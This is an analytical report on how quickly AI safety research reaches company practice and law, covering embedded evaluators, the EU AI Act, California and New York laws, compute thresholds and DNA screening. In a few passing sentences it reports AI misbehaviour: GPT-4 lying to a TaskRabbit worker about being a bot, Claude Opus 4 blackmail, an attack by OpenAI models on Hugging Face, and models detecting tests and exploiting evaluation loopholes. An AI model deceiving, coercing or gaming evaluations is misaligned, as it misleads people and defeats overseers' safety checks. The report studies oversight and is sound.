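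Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access". The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. The company compares them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

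OpenAI's program is more limited. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, set out pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

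The four groups have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December, with access it calls "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

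Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the most direct route from finding to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. He thinks this looks much like contract work. Such an arrangement may well speed up adoption, but a contractor is a weaker check on its client than an independent examiner.

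Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by testing a finding on a company's unreleased models, which would spare the company some of the work of repeating outside research. Their public reports could also add pressure to adopt the finding. There is no good evidence yet that either happens. OpenAI's pilots are too new to have produced results. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), isn't evidence either, because the reviewers worked only from the company's written report, under older terms that allowed a veto.

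The closest thing to evidence comes from an earlier exercise. In March, METR (2026) reported that a test of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents had found several new vulnerabilities, some of which had since been patched. So inside access can lead to fixes, but METR gave no dates for the patches, and Anthropic might have found the same problems without help.

Confidentiality will make later cases hard to judge as well. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in its October announcement. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. To measure a lag, outsiders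 would also need to know when an evaluator reported a problem and when the company made a change because of it.

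## How long did ideas about testing dangerous capabilities take to become law?

The idea that developers should test AI models for dangerous capabilities entered a statute, the EU's AI Act, 12 months after the paper that set it out in detail. The Act's testing duty took effect 27 months after the paper, and the European Commission could not fine companies for ignoring it until 39 months after. Five months after the paper, the US president signed an order requiring companies to report test results. That duty applied three months later, but a new president revoked the order before it was 15 months old. Research influenced what these rules require, but the success of ChatGPT probably had more influence on when governments wrote them.

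### The proposal of May 2023

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued that developers and regulators need to know whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. They gave tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of extreme harm. They listed nine dangerous capabilities a model might have: cyberattacks, deception, manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, recognizing when it is being tested, and spreading copies of itself.

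Under the proposal, test results would affect decisions throughout a model's life. Before a large training run, a developer would test weaker models for warning signs and delay the run if the results were bad enough. It would test again during training, before release and after major updates, and give outside researchers and auditors access to the model. Even a coding assistant meant only for the company's own engineers might need testing before use.

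Shevlane and colleagues suggested that policymakers set up formal reporting of test results, invest in outside evaluators, require external audits, and write rules that keep models posing extreme risks off the market. Governments have taken up these suggestions at very different speeds, so there is no single lag between the paper and government action.

ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release to see whether they could spread copies of themselves. OpenAI and its outside testers had also examined GPT-4's ability to carry out cyberattacks and buy certain chemicals. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so counting from then adds two months to every lag.

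The May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues is a fairer starting point for tests of dangerous capabilities than earlier work on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Counting from February 2022, when DeepMind researchers published a paper on using one language model to red-team another, would add 15 months, but those researchers were looking mainly for offensive text and leaked personal data.

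### From promises to penalties

The table gives the number of calendar months from May 2023 to each later step.

| Step | Adopted | Duties apply | Penalties possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 (2) | Voluntary | None |
| US executive order | October 2023 (5) | January 2024 (8) | Revoked January 2025 (20) |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 (12) | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | May 2024 (12) | August 2025 (27) | August 2026 (39) |
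| EU code of practice | July 2025 (26) | Voluntary | None |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 (28) | January 2026 (32) | January 2026 (32) |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 (31) | January 2027 (44) | January 2027 (44) |
| US framework for access before release | June 2026 (37) | Voluntary | None |

The earliest steps were promises by companies. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks listing the risks they would consider intolerable.

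President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first binding step. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful models. The reports had to include a model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing", as quoted in *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the technical demands of AI rules. The order did not forbid releasing a model that did badly. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A president can issue or revoke an executive order with only a signature, which can be much faster than passing or repealing a statute.

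Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes further and requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

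European Sources Online dates the Act's final approval by the member states to 21 May 2024. The chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 113 made one exception, for the article that lets the Commission fine the models' providers. This left the providers' duties unenforceable for a year. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face became public in July 2026, just before that year ended.

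The 39 months end on the day the Commission could first fine a company, but the first fine may come much later. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission wanted another 38 people for enforcement, but hiring them depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

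Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, exactly one year before he signed SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable critical harm. It would also have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

The final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could be catastrophic, what safeguards it applies if so, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must also summarize its assessments when it releases a model. Companies choose their own tests, so the state has little basis for objecting to weak ones. But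 the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company doesn't follow its framework.

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main duty of large developers is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, while California usually allows 15 days.

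The state laws could also be short-lived. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Federal policy has since moved partway back toward testing. A June 2026 executive order, issued 37 months after the paper, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It formally requires less of companies than the 2023 order did.

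The four suggestions to policymakers therefore have four different lags. Reporting became mandatory in the United States within eight months, lapsed, and returned through state law. Britain also invested quickly in evaluation, opening an institute to test frontier models in November 2023. The lag for mandatory audits in California is still unknown, because an early version of SB 53 required them from 2030 but a late amendment removed the requirement. A rule against releasing models that pose extreme risks reached Newsom in 2024 but did not become law. The Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model, but Article 55 does not specify which test results would make a model too dangerous to sell.

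### What research contributed

A short lag doesn't show that the paper caused the rule. The White House commitments came two months after the paper, which was very little time for it to have led to them. Shevlane and colleagues included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three companies were already testing models or developing tests. The paper and the commitments more likely both came from that work.

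The paper also can't have prompted the EU's decision to regulate general-purpose models, because the European Parliament's lead committees voted for duties on such models on 11 May 2023, about two weeks before it appeared. The Commission's 2021 proposal had not covered them, and Shevlane and colleagues did point out the weakness of focusing on high-risk uses, since a capable model could be dangerous even in a seemingly harmless setting. In the introductory note to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Smuha connects the addition of general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI, and Reuel and colleagues write that ChatGPT's release made policymakers pay much more attention to AI.

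Researchers had more influence on how companies are to carry out Article 55. The details are in the EU's code of practice, and the independent experts the Commission appointed to lead its drafting included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, two of the paper's authors. Under the code, companies are to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, which all correspond to capabilities on the 2023 list. Another author, Jade Leung, became chief technology officer of the British institute. These appointments show how the research could reach officials, but not which sentences it changed.

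California's drafting history is the best documented. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says the bill draws on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report by Newsom's expert group. Computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and mathematician Jennifer Chayes led that group. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had helped propose and promote SB 1047 as a co-sponsor.

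An earlier version of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities", the researchers' term, before amendments merged that definition into "catastrophic risk". The final definition covers a model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. It leaves out manipulation and political strategy. Its threshold for harm is also much lower than the paper's, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

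The committee's analysis also cites individual experiments. In one, conducted before GPT-4's release, the model tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that blocks bots. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision. That result took 30 months to reach the analysis, while Anthropic's report of blackmail by Claude Opus 4 took four months.

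These citations are weak evidence that the experiments changed the law. The committee's staff prepared the analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, eight months after the bill was introduced and two days before its final passage, so the citations could hardly have inspired the bill, though they could help to justify it. The analysis also cites Sharma and colleagues' study of sycophancy, a problem SB 53 does not address.

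New York's final text draws more on California's law than on new research. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments addressed this by aligning the bill with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Copying an existing law can make later laws faster to pass, but it also spreads the compromises in the first one.

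ChatGPT's success therefore explains the timing of the laws better than the research does, at least in Europe. The research gave legislators specific requirements to place on companies once they wanted to act. Without it, they might have passed vaguer laws at about the same time, although nobody can test that.

### Thresholds based on computing power

A law that requires testing must also specify which models need it. Most of these rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer performs to train a model. A common approximation is

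C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations.

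That model would be above the EU's threshold and below the American one. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be among the most capable, so the duties in Article 55 apply. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same number. New York's bill originally combined that number with a training cost above $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopted California's definition.

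The idea of measuring compute has a clear basis in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020. The paper showed that language models improve predictably as developers use more compute, data and parameters. Compute became a regulatory threshold 45 months later in the United States and 52 months later in the EU.

The specific thresholds had a weaker basis, because no known experiment had shown that models become dangerous at either one. Officials appear to have chosen them to cover the current or next generation of models. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the EU's threshold was just below the largest models of 2023 and the American one was a few times above them.

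Such a threshold becomes outdated if developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. A capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could release a model below that threshold without publishing one. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which brings more models under the requirement. But it doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer prompts, which is now another source of capability.

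Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a law covers a model. Reuel and colleagues warned in 2024 that regulators had no way to verify whether a company was training a large model. SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify.

California's legislators knew that the compute threshold could miss dangerous models. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom had objected that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. His expert group then advised lawmakers to make sure they could change both the threshold's value and what it measured. The committee acknowledged that more efficient training could lower the compute needed for a dangerous model. Even so, late amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, leaving only the Department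 of Technology's yearly recommendations to the legislature.

The EU can respond faster. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* says the Commission can amend the criteria through delegated acts, which don't require a new law. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as high-risk in this sense, based on its capabilities, number of users and other measures. In *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission says it is reviewing the threshold. The EU's lower threshold also leaves more room for efficiency gains, since it covers models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations that California's law leaves out.

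Compute remains attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while capabilities only become clear from tests. It works reasonably well for deciding which models to test but is a bad measure of danger, and a law that uses it to decide who must report anything at all could miss capable models trained with little compute.

### Was the science ready?

Reuel and colleagues object that governments have required evaluations that researchers don't yet know how to do well. Article 55 requires standardized protocols, but when the EU approved it, many risks had no test, and researchers were unsure whether the existing tests measured what they were supposed to. They worry that such rules could burden companies without making their products safer, and could favor the largest companies, which can best afford to comply.

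Shevlane and colleagues had listed many of the same problems. A test can miss an ability that nobody has thought to look for. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers found that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. A model that recognizes it is being tested could behave well only during the test, and officials might trust a good result too much.

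Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has since become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Good test results were therefore becoming less reassuring when the EU's testing duty became enforceable.

Auditing is not mature either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an outside audit could provide. Current audits reach at most the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at the top one could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. If California had kept its audit requirement, auditors would have had until 2030 to improve their methods.

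Defenders of these laws can reply that the details can change. Under Article 55, until the EU publishes a formal standard, companies may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, which experts can revise without amending the Act. Companies that don't use the code can propose another adequate method. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code and Meta did not. SB 53 is even more flexible, because companies write their own frameworks and must review them at least once a year.

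Experience in the EU supports only part of this reply. A code that experts can update is a workable substitute, but only if it is updated in time. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after its legal deadline but 23 days before the duties applied. Formal standards have been slower. The EU's 2026 amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and cites the late preparation of standards as one reason why complying with those rules had become more burdensome than expected.

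California's flexibility creates a different risk, that a company could weaken its own framework. SaferAI's researchers found that some companies did this without clear justification when frameworks were voluntary. SB 53 still allows it, but a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The objection therefore applies more strongly to treating a test as proof of safety than to requiring tests. A company can report what it tested and what it found even if its methods are imperfect, and regulators need such reports to learn which methods work. A rule that automatically allowed the sale of any model with good test results would depend on evaluations whose reliability nobody can yet confirm. If the count started only when researchers had a reliable way to rule out dangerous capabilities, the lag would be negative, because the law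 came first.

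## How quickly do governments respond to AI, and what makes them faster?

Government responses have taken from four months to more than 20 years. Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data four months after ChatGPT's launch. In 2004, a Harvard biologist proposed that companies screen every synthetic DNA order for dangerous sequences, and the United States still has no law requiring all of them to do so. The fastest governments mostly used powers they already had. But there are few cases, and the fast ones tend to share several advantages, so it is hard to tell which advantages mattered.

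### Six milestones in four jurisdictions

The most direct comparison of governments is a 2026 LessWrong post that covers six milestones in language models, self-driving cars and protein-structure prediction. For each milestone, the post gives the dates of the announcement, the first official acknowledgement and the first binding rule in the United States, the EU, Britain and China. It divides the total lag into recognition lag, from announcement to acknowledgement, and response lag, from acknowledgement to binding rule.

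For ChatGPT in the EU, the recognition lag is −19 months because the Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied 51 months after the proposal, so the total lag is 32 months. If the European Parliament's committee vote of May 2023 counts as the acknowledgement instead, the recognition lag is 5 months and the response lag is 27, which gives the same total.

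The author counted a case as unfinished (right-censored) if no binding rule had taken effect by 31 December 2025. So many American and British cases were unfinished that neither country has a median response time. China was the fastest on every milestone it had completed. It had binding rules for self-driving cars after nine and a half months, compared with 24 months in the United States. No jurisdiction had a binding rule aimed at AI systems like AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and could help people design dangerous ones.

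The post gives two sets of medians. In the first, China's median total lag is 10.2 months and the EU's is between 32.1 and 62.2. In the second, which the author calls a "collapsed milestone analysis", China's is 31 months and the EU's is at least 62. The post does not explain the difference, but the dates suggest that the second analysis merged related milestones. If all the language models count as one milestone that began with OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in May 2020, China's rules on synthetic media followed after 31 months and the EU's duties for general-purpose models after 62. The EU's lower figure in the first set, 32.1 months, matches the time from ChatGPT to those duties. If this reading is right, the medians differ mainly because the two analyses measure the lag from different models.

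The milestones also overlap. The author counts 8.5 months for China's response to ChatGPT and 5.0 months for its response to GPT-4, but both counts end on 15 August 2023, when a single set of rules on generative AI took effect. The regulator had published its draft that April, four weeks after GPT-4's release. The second count is shorter because GPT-4 came out later, when the rules were already on their way, not because China sped up. The author warns of the same effect in the EU figures.

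Sources disagree about whether governments are responding quickly. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, describes a move from voluntary guidelines to binding rules "at an unprecedented pace". Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2026) summarizes research that found most governments still relying on guidelines. Both can be true because governments usually acknowledge a new capability quickly but take much longer to write binding rules. The LessWrong data show the same pattern.

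AI regulation looks quick compared with regulation of older technologies, but the comparison depends on when you start counting. The LessWrong post gives 23 years from the first powered flight to federal aviation rules in the United States. That figure is counted from the invention, while the time for AI is counted from a particular product. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took almost 13 years if counted from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the current wave of AI.

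### From capability to law and from research to law

The LessWrong figures measure the time from a capability to a law. Converting them into a lag from research to law also requires knowing how long before or after the capability the research appeared, which varies widely. The EU's duties came 32 months after ChatGPT and 27 months after the paper that set out dangerous-capability evaluations in detail, because the paper appeared shortly after ChatGPT. The 2004 proposal to screen DNA orders came 16 years before AlphaFold 2, so a lag counted from the proposal is 16 years longer than one counted from AlphaFold 2.

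The response lag is the more useful part for researchers. Whether a product or a paper persuaded officials to act, they still have to draft a rule, consult on it and adopt it. A finding that reaches a government before this process starts will probably take at least the length of the process to get into law. A finding that arrives during the drafting could get into law much sooner, as happened with model evaluations in the EU.

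### Four responses to ChatGPT

Government responses to ChatGPT allow the closest comparison, because every government faced the same product on the same day, 30 November 2022. The LessWrong post ranks four responses by speed, but measures the time to a different kind of event for each. The last column of the table shows the time until companies first had to comply for all four.

| Response | Event the post counts to | Days after launch | Days until companies had to comply |
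|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order to OpenAI | Regulator issues the order | About 120 | About 120 |
| China's rules on generative AI | Rules take effect | 258 | 258 |
| US executive order | President signs it | 334 | 424 |
| EU AI Act | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 373 | 976 |

The EU was only 39 days behind the United States by the post's count, but a year and a half behind by the second count.

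Italy was fastest because its data-protection authority could already stop a company from processing personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The United States relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. China built on its earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Only the EU wrote a comprehensive new law. The LessWrong author concludes that existing legal powers are the most consistent predictor of a quick response.

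Regulators can use existing powers only against the harms that legislators had in mind when they granted them. Italy's order concerned personal data and children's access, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and an age check. The regulator could not have used the GDPR to make OpenAI test whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Italy's four-month response time also excludes the more than six years that the GDPR took to go from proposal to application.

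Writing a new law based on an old one is also much slower than using the old law's powers directly. The AI Act borrows much from the GDPR, including risk assessments, supervisory authorities and its reach over foreign companies, but it still took years.

### Twenty years of proposals on synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences customers send them. Screening an order means comparing its sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe screening as the main point for stopping a harmful design, including one made with AI, from becoming physical material.

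The idea of screening DNA orders is much older than today's AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history with a 2002 experiment in which scientists built a working poliovirus from commercially available DNA. Two years later, the Harvard biologist George Church circulated one of the first proposals to screen all orders.

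| Date | Step in the United States | Years since Church's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | Church proposes screening all orders | 0 |
| December 2006 | A federal advisory board recommends mandatory common standards | 2.5 |
| October 2010 | The government publishes voluntary guidance | 6.3 |
| April 2024 | A White House framework makes screening a condition of federal research funding | 19.8 |
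| May 2025 | A new president orders agencies to revise or replace the framework | 20.9 |
| November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement | 22.4 |
| October 2027 | The replacement is due to be in full force | 23.3 |

Screening is therefore becoming mandatory for part of the American market. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that a federal agency has tested. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation. Privately funded labs and companies can still buy from anyone. At least 22 years after Church's proposal, no law yet covers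 every seller.

The government chose voluntary guidance partly because the 2006 advisory board found that scientists did not agree on how to define a dangerous sequence. The officials who took up the board's report also preferred guidance because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need to set up a regulator. But the government did not finish revising the guidance until 2023, 13 years after publishing it, so it made little use of that flexibility.

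Companies moved much sooner. Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001, and by 2009 several large manufacturers had agreed on a common protocol. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. The long wait for a law has therefore mattered most for the companies least inclined to screen, which are the ones a buyer with bad intentions would look for.

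The delay has probably also made the rule less useful. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces of DNA. They also warn that AI agents may defeat many current screening procedures. Their organization, Sentinel Bio, funds work on screening and remains optimistic that better software and screening shorter pieces can help, but it accepts that it may one day have to lower the priority of screening.

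### Attention, prepared text and narrow scope

Public attention appears to make governments act, though the evidence is a correlation. The LessWrong author listed regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 by hand and found an average of 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's launch and 1.00 per month afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* offers a plausible explanation: a free product made generative AI familiar to the public and left policymakers in urgent need of rules and definitions. The increase coincided with a surge in online searches and the most favorable sustained news coverage of AI in the data, so governments may act even when the public is not alarmed. But the author's statistical tests could not establish whether attention leads to regulation or both grew at the same time.

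Attention doesn't always produce a binding rule. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues write that the story led to calls for stricter regulation, but the US government's first guidance came four years later and was not binding.

Officials can also act faster if someone has already written the text. President Biden's order of October 2023 called for rules on DNA screening, and the White House published its framework six months later. It could draw on guidance that the health department had just finished revising. New York copied much of its final AI safety law from California's. But after the May 2025 order, the White House took 18 months to replace its own framework, even though it had a complete text to start from. NTI says this was 15 months past the order's deadline. The replacement may have taken longer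 partly because it is more ambitious. It requires federal testing of the software, while the old framework relied mostly on suppliers' own assurances.

Congress has also drafted legislation. A bipartisan Senate bill from January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis companies screen their orders, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting such a requirement (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Neither the Senate bill nor a similar House bill had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

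Narrow rules seem to move faster than broad ones. China regulated recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI one after another instead of waiting for a comprehensive law. New Zealand's government, by contrast, put mandatory DNA screening into a general bill on gene technology. Mehta and Hopkins report that the bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which are far more controversial than screening.

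These cases can't show how much each factor contributes. China's rules were narrow, but they also built on earlier ones, and a Chinese agency can issue them without a vote in the legislature. A narrow bill in the US Congress might not move as fast. Mehta and Hopkins explain the recent American activity on DNA screening with a theory by the political scientist John Kingdon, in which policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favorable politics coincide. The theory would explain why a solution was available for so long with so little effect. As evidence, Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. However, the 18 include letters, reports and bills that never passed, so they are better evidence of growing interest than of binding rules.

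These figures also don't measure whether a rule worked. An order that a company can satisfy in four weeks counts as a success in a dataset of lags, even if it doesn't address the most serious risks.

### Deadlines that move

The date when companies have to obey a law can change after the law is passed. The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved that deadline when it took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules were due to apply.

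| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Months from the 2021 proposal to the new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

The main official reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets general requirements and leaves standards bodies to turn them into procedures engineers can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have these standards and other guidance before the duties began.

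Standards are slow elsewhere too. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, records that the international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, praised the standard but said it took far too long. A law that depends on such a standard can't work properly until the standard exists, however quickly legislators pass the law.

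The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, probably in part because companies could follow the code of practice while waiting for a formal standard. The Digital Omnibus also contains a rule that needed little technical preparation. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rule bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amending law took effect.

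Postponing the high-risk rules was defensible, because companies would otherwise have had to comply before anyone had settled what the rules meant in practice. But the delay also rewarded companies that had put off preparing. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, according to Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the final law sets fixed dates instead, so late standards will not delay the duties again unless legislators amend the Act a second time.

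Anyone measuring these lags should therefore treat a future application date as a forecast. A dataset compiled in early 2026 could have listed a lag of 63 months from proposal to application for the stand-alone high-risk rules. By the end of July, that figure would have been 16 months too short.

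## How does the lag change what a research result is worth?

Suppose a safety research project takes one year and the decision it could improve is expected in about two. In a simple model, cutting the average adoption lag from five years to four months raises the result's chance of arriving in time from 17% to 52%. A late result may still be useful if the decision can be revised and the result isn't out of date.

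The value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before making a decision, usually because it makes a wrong choice less likely (*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*). Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous flaw. Releasing a sound model is worth 100, releasing a flawed one is worth −600, and holding the model back is worth 0. Without a test, the company would release the model and expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30. With a perfect test, it would release only a sound model and expect 0.9 × 100 = 90. The test is therefore worth 90 − 30 = 60, minus its cost. If no result could change the company's choice, the test would be worth nothing.

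### The chance of arriving in time

Suppose a research project takes r years, adoption takes L more years, and a decision will be made in D years. The result can affect that decision only if r + L is less than D.

Nobody knows the lag, L, or the time to the decision, D, in advance. The simplest assumption is that both follow exponential distributions, so the chance of each event happening in the next month stays the same however long people have already waited for it. If adoption happens at a rate of λ per year and the decision at a rate of μ per year, the mean lag is 1/λ years and the mean time to the decision is 1/μ years.

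The chance that the decision is still open when the research ends is exp(−μr). From then on, either adoption or the decision will come first. Together they happen at a rate of λ + μ, and adoption accounts for λ of that, so it comes first with probability λ/(λ + μ). If L and D are independent, the chance of arriving in time is

P(r + L < D) = exp(−μr) × λ / (λ + μ)

If a project takes one year and the mean time to decision is two years, μ is 0.5 and the first factor is about 0.61, so there is a 39% chance that the decision comes before the research is finished. With a mean lag of five years, λ is 0.2, the second factor is about 0.29, and the result has about a 17% chance of arriving in time. With a mean lag of four months, λ is 3, the second factor is about 0.86, and that chance rises to about 52%. The test worth 60 in the earlier example would be worth about 10 with the long lag and 31 with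 the short one.

These inputs are illustrative. Five years is close to the 65 months that RLHF took to reach a product, and four months is close to the probable lag for Constitutional AI, but neither case shows what is typical. RLHF's 65 months also include years of further research, so using that figure for L and adding a separate r would count some of that research twice.

Speeding up the slower of the two stages, research or adoption, helps more. With a mean lag of five years, finishing the project in six months instead of a year raises the chance that the result is adopted in time from 17% to 22%, while halving the lag raises it to 27%. With a mean lag of four months, finishing six months sooner raises the chance from 52% to 67%, while halving the lag raises it only to 56%.

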